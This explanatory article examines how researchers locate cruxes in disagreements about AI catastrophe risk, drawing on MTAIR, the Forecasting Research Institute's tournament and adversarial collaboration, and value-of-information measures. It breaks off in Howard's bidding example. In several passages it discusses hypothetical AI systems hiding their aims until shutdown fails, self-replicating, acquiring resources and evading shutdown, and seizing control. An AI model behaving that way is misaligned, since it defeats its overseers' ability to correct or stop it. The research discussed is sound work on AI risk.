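# The value of naming the cruxes in disagreements about AI risk when nobody converges

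## What it means to locate a disagreement about AI risk

Locating a disagreement means showing which assumptions lead two people to different conclusions. In debates about artificial intelligence, researchers mainly do this for the question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Informed people give answers that differ by factors of a hundred or more, and the gap is wide even between AI specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record on short-range questions. Long argument has done little to narrow the gap. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) notes that one research team put opposing experts through months of structured exchange and got little convergence.

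Some researchers therefore have a more modest aim. They ask the parties to set out the reasoning behind each estimate in a common form, then look for where the two lines of reasoning diverge. People disagree about whether this is worth anything if nobody's estimate changes.

### Cruxes, parameters and decompositions

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. Someone may expect catastrophe because she thinks AI abilities will jump suddenly, leaving no time to correct mistakes. The speed of progress is a crux for her, because she would think catastrophe less likely if she learned that progress would be gradual. Two people can argue for hours about a question that isn't a crux for either of them.

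A *parameter* is a quantity that a risk model takes as input, such as the probability of one step on the way to catastrophe. The *decomposition* is the way the model splits one overall probability into steps or factors. Models of AI catastrophe often use a chain of steps, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, whose running example is cyber attacks, instead divides the risk into scenarios and describes each by how often someone sets it in motion, how likely the rest of the sequence is to follow, and how much harm would result.

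A parameter in a model can also be a crux for a person, but it doesn't have to be. Someone can fill in every parameter of a model and still hold an overall view that doesn't depend on any of them.

### A three-step example

Two hypothetical analysts, A and B, agree on how AI might cause a catastrophe this century, step by step, and on the probabilities of the first two steps.

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
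| 1. Developers build AI systems that plan and act better than people do | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2. Given step 1, some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Given steps 1 and 2, people permanently lose control to them | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Product | 20% | 0.12% |

A's total is about 167 times B's, and within this model the whole disagreement lies in step 3. If A keeps the first two numbers but uses B's third, A's total becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.003, or 0.12%, the same as B's. If B uses A's third number instead, B's total rises to 20%.

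Real disputes are seldom so clean, and a general method of dividing up the gap uses logarithms. Write A's probabilities as a₁, a₂, a₃ and B's as b₁, b₂, b₃. The ratio of the two totals is the product of the ratios at each step, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(total A / total B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + log(a₃/b₃)

Dividing any term on the right by the left-hand side gives that step's share of the gap. In the example, the first two terms are log 1, which is zero, and step 3's share is 100%.

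Now suppose that B had reached the same 0.12% by multiplying 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.03. The ratios between A's and B's numbers are then 2, 5 and about 16.7. Their base-10 logarithms are 0.30, 0.70 and 1.22, which add up to 2.22, so their shares of the total are roughly 14%, 31% and 55%. Replacing just one of A's numbers with B's would now not be enough to bring A to B's answer. Even with B's third number, A would still be at 1.2%, ten times B's estimate.

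This calculation uses logarithms because the log shares are the same in any order of swaps, while changes in percentage points depend on the order. If A adopts B's third number first, the total drops by 18.8 points, from 20% to 1.2%. If A adopts it last, the total drops by less than 2 points, from 2% to 0.12%.

Dividing a disagreement into shares works only for chains of multiplication, and it fails when either party puts a step at exactly zero. If B were more worried than A about one step, that step's share would be negative and the others would add up to more than 100%. The shares also depend on how finely the model divides the problem. Suppose the analysts split step 3 into whether the systems try to take control and whether they then succeed, and A answers 1 and 0.5 while B answers 0.06 and 0.05. The totals are unchanged, but step 3's 100% share divides into about 55% for the attempt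 and 45% for its success. Step 3 is still the correct location of the disagreement, but it is too vague to show how much comes from each part.

### What a shared model can do to a dispute

Three things can happen when people with different estimates put their dispute into a model like this one.

Their conclusions may move closer, which is *convergence*. Suppose A explains how an AI system might acquire money and computers, and B raises the third number from 0.003 to 0.03. B's total rises to 1.2%, and the ratio between the two analysts' totals falls from 167 to 17. The gap in percentage points barely changes, from 19.9 to 18.8. A claim that two parties converged or didn't therefore means little without a stated measure of distance.

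A and B may also find the source of the gap without changing their estimates. B believes that operators would see many small failures before a large one and would shut dangerous systems down in time. A believes that capable systems would hide their aims until a shutdown no longer worked. Neither persuades the other, but both accept that the gap comes from step 3, and each has given a reason for their view of that step that the other could, in principle, investigate.

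In the third case, the gap moves into an input that nobody can inspect. Suppose B never had a view about step 3. B started from a sense that the overall risk must be about one in a thousand, granted 0.8 and 0.5 for the sake of argument, and

chose 0.003 for the last step because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.003 is 0.0012. When asked for reasons, B can offer only a general distrust of long arguments about unprecedented events.

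The second and third cases have the same table of numbers and the same log shares. To tell them apart, someone has to ask B whether, if convincing evidence put step 3 at 0.5, B would accept a total of 20% or go back and lower the first two numbers. Step 3 is a crux for B if B would accept the 20%, but if B would lower the other numbers, it is only where B happened to enter the doubt.

### Five kinds of disagreement

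Even a sincere disagreement over one number can have several sources. If A counts a voluntary handover of power to AI as a loss of control and B does not, part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.003 comes from how they define the term. Koçak and colleagues provide a scheme for sorting such cases. They used several language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast and classify each premise as one of five kinds. The examples below are taken or paraphrased from their material.

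| Kind | What the claim asserts | An example from AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Do chatbots give makers of biological weapons meaningful help beyond search engines and libraries? |
| Forecasting | Something will happen | Will AI abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? |
| Causal | One thing brings about or prevents another | Could many well-behaved AI systems stop a rogue one? |
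| Definitional | A term covers certain things | Is a warning that nobody can test a scientific claim, or speculation? |
| Evaluative | Something is good, bad or worth doing | Does a change that benefits people on average call for urgent action on behalf of those it harms? |

Different kinds of disagreement call for different treatment. More data can settle a factual dispute, and forecasters can revise their views as events unfold. Research and critical tests can narrow a causal dispute. People who differ over definitions need to translate each other's terms, and people who differ over values may have to bargain.

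The scheme also separates disagreements that stand alone from those that depend on others. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, differ on seven points in the analysis. Four of these would be resolved if the two agreed on whether AI capability will arrive gradually. The three that stand alone are that question about pace, whether good AI systems can make a failure recoverable, and whether society's record of inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

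Across 7,477 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, the roots of disagreement were on average 40% causal questions, 26% forecasts, 19% factual questions and 11% evaluative questions. If those figures are sound, most of the dispute is of a kind that evidence could in principle reduce. They deserve some caution because language models did the sorting, and the two human reviewers the paper describes judged the arguments extracted at an earlier stage. The speakers were also guests on a technically minded podcast, talking in public.

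The scheme is a poor fit for disputes about whether a probability estimate, or a type of evidence, gives anyone good grounds for belief. Where the models' labels for such disputes did not fit the five kinds, the authors classed the disputes as "evaluative". They concede that the scheme does not properly distinguish a disagreement about the world from a disagreement about what counts as a reason. The B who reasoned backwards from a total disagrees with A about what counts as a reason.

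### From double crux to MTAIR

The search for cruxes began as a conversation technique in the community where much of the AI-risk debate takes place. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches the technique, called "double crux", at its workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim, such as that pupils should wear uniforms, look for a second, more concrete claim on which they also disagree and which would change *either* person's mind about the first. The second claim might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The supporter would give up uniforms if this proved false, and the opponent would accept them if it proved true.

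In CFAR's procedure, two people define their terms and find specific test cases, and then each lists possible cruxes. They compare lists to find a shared crux, imagine it resolved each way to check that their minds would change, and repeat the process on that claim until they reach something they can research. CFAR says that finding the shared crux "counts as victory" even before anyone has settled it. The two people now agree on how the smaller question bears on the larger one, and their remaining difference is about evidence. This is an early statement of the idea that people can make progress without converging.

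The same account describes the search for cruxes as the least developed part of the method. It also acknowledges that a person may have perhaps eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, so refuting any one of them would not change the conclusion. Support for the technique comes from the organisation's experience with it, and *Double Crux*, Sabien's version in CFAR's handbook, still labels the material as preliminary.

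In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah applied the idea to a research field. Their post, announced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019), maps controversial hypotheses about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their overseers intend. The map is a diagram of questions joined by arrows. One question is whether the first AI systems to match people at nearly all economically relevant mental work will behave like single agents pursuing goals. Others are whether abilities will grow explosively before that point and whether they will do so after it. Readers who answer yes to these questions have more reason to want near-proof that a system is safe before anyone runs it, while those who answer no have more reason to trust that problems can be corrected along the way.

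An arrow in Cottier and Shah's map shows that one hypothesis provides evidence about another, not that it strictly implies it, and the map contains no probabilities. They also left out premises that were important but apparently uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, so the map helps most with disputes inside that community. An outsider who rejects one of those premises will not find that disagreement on the map.

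The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, or MTAIR, enlarged the map from 2021 and set out to put numbers in it. David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led the work. As *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes it, the model consists of nodes for hypotheses and cruxes, links for the relations between them, and final outputs that give the likelihood of various failures. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, lists the parts:

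- analogies and general prior beliefs about intelligence, such as lessons from human evolution;
- technical paths to high-level machine intelligence;
- how abilities might advance after that, including self-improvement and sudden jumps;
- whether machine-learning systems will come to contain optimisers with objectives of their own;
- what different programmes of safety research could change;
- the ways in which people might lose control.

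A disagreement about one part of this structure can affect conclusions several steps away. Whether advanced AI will behave like an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself. Whether self-modification is feasible affects how fast its abilities could grow, and the speed of growth affects the chance of catastrophe. Two people who argue about the chance of catastrophe may therefore do so because they disagree about whether AI will behave like an agent.

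The authors hoped to improve discussion by bringing scattered debates into one presentation. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to their series of posts, also lists exploration, planning and decision support as possible uses, and asks readers for criticism as a form of expert input. Agreement is not among these stated goals, though members of the project pointed to a dispute over disused oil platforms off California in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on one plan.

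Most of the early work was qualitative. In 2023, members of the project built an interactive version around Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Users set six probabilities with sliders, and the software multiplies them. The tool also included outside reviewers' estimates, with a few blanks where a reviewer had been reluctant to accept this way of dividing up the argument.

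### The claim and its denial

Those who think that naming cruxes is progress in its own right can argue that it produces a short list of questions on which the two sides' overall estimates depend, where before there was no way to choose between the estimates. Researchers can then focus on the questions that account for the gap. Each party has also committed itself to specific claims that critics can attack one at a time. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter that builds on MTAIR, describes this as disagreeing productively about premises instead of conclusions. The main beneficiaries may be outsiders who have a decision to make and no estimate to defend, and they benefit whether or not the original parties ever change their minds.

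One objection is that naming a crux only relabels the dispute. A factor of 167 between two totals has become a factor of 167 between two entries in a table, and nobody knows anything more about AI. The entries describe events that have never happened, so no record supports them, and dividing the gap into percentages makes guesses look like measurements. The parties may disagree about how far to trust such arguments, what counts as evidence, or what to value, and a model has no parameter for these. On this view, a named crux can leave people worse off than an unexplained disagreement, because they will direct money, monitoring and diplomacy to wherever the gap appears in the model, with more confidence than they had before.

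## What happened when forecasters named their cruxes

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. In 2023, it asked people who disagreed about AI to find their cruxes, the questions that divided them. In 2025, it checked the first of the tournament's forecasts against events.

### The 2022 tournament

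*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, as well as written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had an incentive both to persuade and to listen.

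The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recall in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither group persuaded the other much. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

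The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the stalemate arose because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, people who knew the subject better and had more time to discuss it should have moved closer to agreement.

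### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study in which opponents agree in advance what evidence would count for each side. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the experts in this group, so the result is unlikely to be due to weak advocates on the concerned side.

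The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics read essays arguing for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

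Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe each person should hold if the event didn't happen.

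Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The three-step example above uses these final medians as the totals for A and B. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, and the gap fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even though their median rose, so whether they became more worried depends on whether the median or the mean is used.

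Outside events contributed a good deal to even this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were reacting to it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited the policy response, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, and one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it. The sixth gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the news but didn't take part in the discussions, so nobody can say how much the discussions contributed.

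Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of those scholars had seen results from their own joint studies, whereas most of the evidence that the AI forecasters chose won't be available until 2030.

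Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for signs that the two sides misunderstood each other. In a closing survey, each side listed the three best arguments for each position, and the lists mostly matched. Both sides, for instance, gave the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for low estimates. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case omits that group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Several participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, each side could state most of the other's case and their estimates remained a factor of 167 apart, so the disagreement probably doesn't come from a failure to explain the arguments.

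### Measuring a crux

An event that sounds important is still a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen or if it would change nobody's mind. FRI therefore scores each question by how far the answer is likely to move a person's estimate, and calls this score the question's "value of information". Economists use that term for the expected gain from learning something before a decision, so *belief-shift value of information* is a clearer name.

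Let p be a person's estimate of catastrophe and c the probability that the crux event happens. Let p₁ be the estimate if it happens and p₀ the estimate if it doesn't. For a consistent forecaster, today's estimate is the average of the two possible later ones:

c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀ = p

A second formula measures the distance between two estimates x and y:

D(x, y) = x·log(x/y) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

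This is what a person who believes x would expect to lose by forecasting y, under a rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The value of information is then the expected distance between the new estimate and the old one:

value of information = c·D(p₁, p) + (1 − c)·D(p₀, p)

With base-10 logarithms, this formula reproduces the figures in Rosenberg and colleagues' worked example. Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The distances are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, and the weighted average is 0.0045.

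That number is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers divide it by the value of a perfect question, one whose answer would let Alice know for certain whether a catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, a perfect question is worth about 0.217, so Alice's question is worth 2.08% of a perfect one. That is good by this standard, and close to the value of the median concerned participant's best question.

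The maximum depends on where a person starts. At 25% it is 0.24, and at 0.1% it is 0.0034, about seventy times less. A sceptic's expected update also has to be small because she starts so low. If she puts catastrophe at 0.1%, she can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher, because that alone would bring the average of her possible future estimates above 0.1%. More generally, she can't give more than a one-in-k chance to her estimate multiplying by k. A low score therefore doesn't show that a sceptic is closed-minded.

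The median sceptic would still raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed people in two separate events of increasing size by 2030. The question scores badly as a crux because the same group put the chance of this at about 0.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately, since readers may want to know what would alarm the sceptics even if the sceptics don't expect it.

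The second measure, *value of discrimination*, applies to two people with estimates a and b. It starts from the distance in both directions:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

This adds what each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. The value of discrimination is today's distance minus the distance expected once the answer is known:

value of discrimination = J(a, b) − [w·J(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w)·J(a₀, b₀)]

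The weight w combines the two people's probabilities for the crux event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Dividing the result by J(a, b) gives the share of the disagreement that the answer would remove. A question with a positive score is a *convergent crux*, and a question with a negative score is a *divergent crux*, meaning the answer would push the two people further apart.

Answering one question can, in principle, remove nearly all of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They differ only because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. The question of whether AI will cause such growth by 2030 scores 99.3% of the maximum.

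### The best shared crux

None of the 2030 questions came anywhere near that for the typical pair. The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question, in its long or short version, had the largest expected reduction in disagreement.

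For the median pair, it would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. The researchers gave these two people the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that testers find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

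The compromise weight for this pair is 22.2%. Applying it to the two possible gaps gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, which is 5.35% of 22.7.

If testers find the abilities, Blake and Yael end up further apart, since Yael becomes more worried and Blake hardly moves. They come closer only if 2030 arrives without such a finding, because Yael then becomes less worried. The group medians follow a similar pattern. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 22.8% after a negative answer, and Rosenberg and colleagues attribute most of the expected convergence to this case.

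The expected reduction also depends on whose probability of the finding one uses. Yael's 31.5% gives an expected gap of 22.7 points, the same as before, while Blake's 15% gives about 20.9. Yael has no reason to expect her estimate to fall on average, so the question narrows the expected gap only to the extent that one gives weight to Blake's view that the finding is unlikely.

The median sceptic gave a 1% chance to the finding that AI could copy itself and escape shutdown, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold to 1%, while the concerned group's would be 25%. The two groups would still differ by a factor of 25 because much of their dispute is about what would follow from such abilities.

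One divergent crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030. Rohin Shah, co-author of the 2019 map of hypotheses, was one of the five. The median pair was Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a sceptic who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire wouldn't move either way. Both thought the halving unlikely, Claire much more so, and learning the answer would therefore widen their disagreement by 10.33% in expectation. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would have ignored the result.

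### Different questions for different people

The next table shows how informative some of the 2030 questions were to each group. The figures are medians, as a percentage of a perfect question's value.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
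| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Leading superforecasters expect technology capable of extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

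Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups' main uncertainties are different, and that research on one group's questions would often do little to persuade the other. When they rank questions by raw value of information, the groups' top five lists share no questions. The rankings overlap more when based on the percentages above, where the METR question is second for the sceptics and not far down the list for the concerned group.

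Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The researchers think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted people would signal new evidence. That's reasonable, but the question is a strange crux because it identifies whom a person trusts but not the fact in dispute. Investigating it would mean finding out what might persuade the superforecasters or the alignment researchers, which is the original problem.

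Six questions, some on popular topics, had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether AI would write journal articles and successful apps by itself, whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed, and whether American growth would average 4%. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, or thought 4% growth was unremarkable by historical standards.

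Economic growth may still be relevant to the dispute. Participants also considered whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, and for the median concerned participant this was the most informative question in the study, at 8.93% of the maximum. Similarly, both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power and resources, yet a question about published demonstrations of this scored zero. One participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce to mean much. A question may therefore have scored zero in the table because of its wording, even if its subject matters to the dispute.

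The numbers are also fragile. Each group had only eleven members, and few of the rankings held up in the researchers' analysis of chance variation. The concerned group started with a 25% estimate of catastrophe. When it spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two escalating events, its median estimate of catastrophe if those events happened was 37%. On the longer version of the question, it was 17%, so the group hadn't settled whether those events should raise or lower its estimate.

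### Why the same event can push people both ways

Participants agreed about the direction of some updates. All but one thought that an AI creating and deploying new AI software on its own would be a bad sign, and the other thought it would make no difference. They split over world growth above 15%. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four expected no effect. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority thinking such growth would be reassuring. Someone who imagines such growth may picture AI that people have learned to control, or AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

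Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding on the METR question would imply. One concerned participant would have raised their risk estimate by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Another would have been slightly reassured, because the finding would mean that testers were good enough to catch the problem. A sceptic noted that the abilities might exist only in a weak form, and that discovering them would prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

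Two people may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine an incident that only technically fits the wording. Their conditional estimates would then differ even if they would respond the same way to any particular event. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation that better wording can reduce but not remove.

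The conditional forecasts also don't show what would cause catastrophe. Participants mostly treated each event as evidence about what sort of world they would be in if it happened. A forecaster might believe that a law makes AI safer and still raise her estimate of the risk on hearing that it had passed, because a government would probably pass it only after something alarming. A large update on a policy question is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy would help.

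### Disagreement beyond 2030

Most of the disagreement remained after the 2030 questions, at least when the researchers considered each one separately. They didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together. The combined effect could be larger than any single score, but the scores can't simply be added to estimate it.

The groups' forecasts were closer over longer horizons. The sceptics gave a 7.6% chance, and the concerned group 35%, to at least one of a set of bad outcomes before 2100, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 30% and 40%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The median concerned participant expected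 AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

So a good part of the apparent dispute about whether AI would go badly was about when it would. This useful result came from a survey that one of the participants had suggested, separate from the crux questions. Timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. The median forecasts for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%. The gap was smaller but still wide for less complete disasters, with medians of 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

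The researchers attribute some of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants tended to start from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of FRI's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments in general or only about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to offer a theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer. The study covered only AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

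### Questions from expert interviews

The collaboration's scores might have been modest only because its participants asked the wrong questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a different method of finding better questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked which plausible events would significantly shift their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Each event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a branching tree. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

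Eight skilled forecasters then made conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this result wasn't statistically significant.

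The highest-scoring interview question, at 6.34% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet with an ineffectual response. Another, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would by 2030 deprive many people in some country of basic freedoms or resources, for instance by keeping at least 5% of citizens from voting in a national election. The best platform question scored 0.28%. A larger share of the interview questions than of the platform questions concerned alignment and concrete harms.

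The factor of nine is weaker evidence than it seems. Platform users choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected those ten for their bearing on extinction, so the standard was easy to beat. Only eight people rated the questions, and they made difficult conditional judgements quickly. They were also relatively sceptical, so the comparison measures what would inform people who share their outlook. Even so, the result is evidence that a deliberate search finds better questions than choosing popular ones does, and that some cruxes were still unidentified in 2023. McCaslin and colleagues concede that the method takes a lot of work.

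### When the first questions came due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In the 2022 forecasts, the superforecasters had expected it in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

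| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Observed score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Observed score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On average, the superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The experts, who were more worried about AI, were less wrong about its progress. But all four results could follow from a single error, underestimating how fast language models would improve, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both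 groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

Participants' accuracy on these 38 short-range questions did not show whose long-range estimates to trust. The correlations between their accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test, because there were few questions and most had little to do with how AI might cause a catastrophe. Still, nobody can yet settle the dispute by pointing to the more accurate forecasters.

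The surprise about AI progress may not bring the estimates together either. One of the collaboration's ten-minute questions asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. If it did, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's median would fall to 20%. Solving novel problems is different from winning an Olympiad medal, but the answers suggest that people can be badly wrong about how fast AI is improving in mathematics and still see little reason to revise their view of catastrophe.

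### Whether the best crux can be scored

The METR question stays open until 31 December 2030. A finding could resolve it as yes before then, but it can resolve as no only at the deadline. Most of the expected convergence would come from a no, and as of October 2026 the deadline is more than four years away.

The answer is yes only if a testing organisation concludes that leading models have all three abilities. An AI system that copied itself once, or avoided a single attempt to switch it off, wouldn't be enough. The wording is also open to dispute on what counts as an "effective" strategy, which organisations have "similar objectives" to METR's, and whether a test in a controlled setting shows what a model could do "in the wild". One concerned participant warned that his forecast varied "massively" depending on what it took to meet the shutdown condition.

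The question's more detailed criteria haven't removed the doubt. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study found some of them confusing. He thought that one condition, on one reading, would be much harder to meet than the rest for models that need specialised hardware, and that humans would need a team of engineers to meet it. Evaluators could therefore agree on everything a model had done and still disagree about whether the answer was yes.

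## Does a named crux show where research is worth most?

Two people can trace their disagreement to a single question that is still a poor thing to study. Research money and expert time are limited, and a crux looks like a better use of them than a topic that is merely popular, but the case for studying it depends on four premises.

The named parameter has to be the real source of the gap. If B in the three-step example picked 0.003 only to reach a total that felt right, a study of whether operators can shut down a rogue system would not change B's total. Someone must also be able to get evidence on the question before making the decision that depends on it. At least one possible answer has to change the choice of somebody who has the power and the will to act on it. A finding that would change a regulator's mind about compulsory testing achieves little if the regulator has no power to require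 it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's scores cover only part of this, because a forecast can move a long way without changing what anybody does.

### What an answer is worth to a decision

*Decision value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the theory in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Write U(a, s) for how good the outcome is if a person takes action a and the world turns out to be in state s. The value of learning everything relevant is

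value of perfect information = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

In the first term, the person learns s and then picks the best action. The term is still an average, because nobody knows beforehand what they will learn. In the second term, the person has to choose now. For a single parameter x, the formula becomes

value of learning x = E[maxₐ E(U | x)] − maxₐ E[U]

If the same action is best whatever x turns out to be, the two terms are equal and the answer is worth nothing.

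Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. It wins if its bid is below the lowest rival bid, and its profit is then its bid minus the cost of the work. The company thinks its cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one or both unknowns.

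| What the company learns | Gain in expected profit |
|---|---|
| Its own cost | 1/96 |
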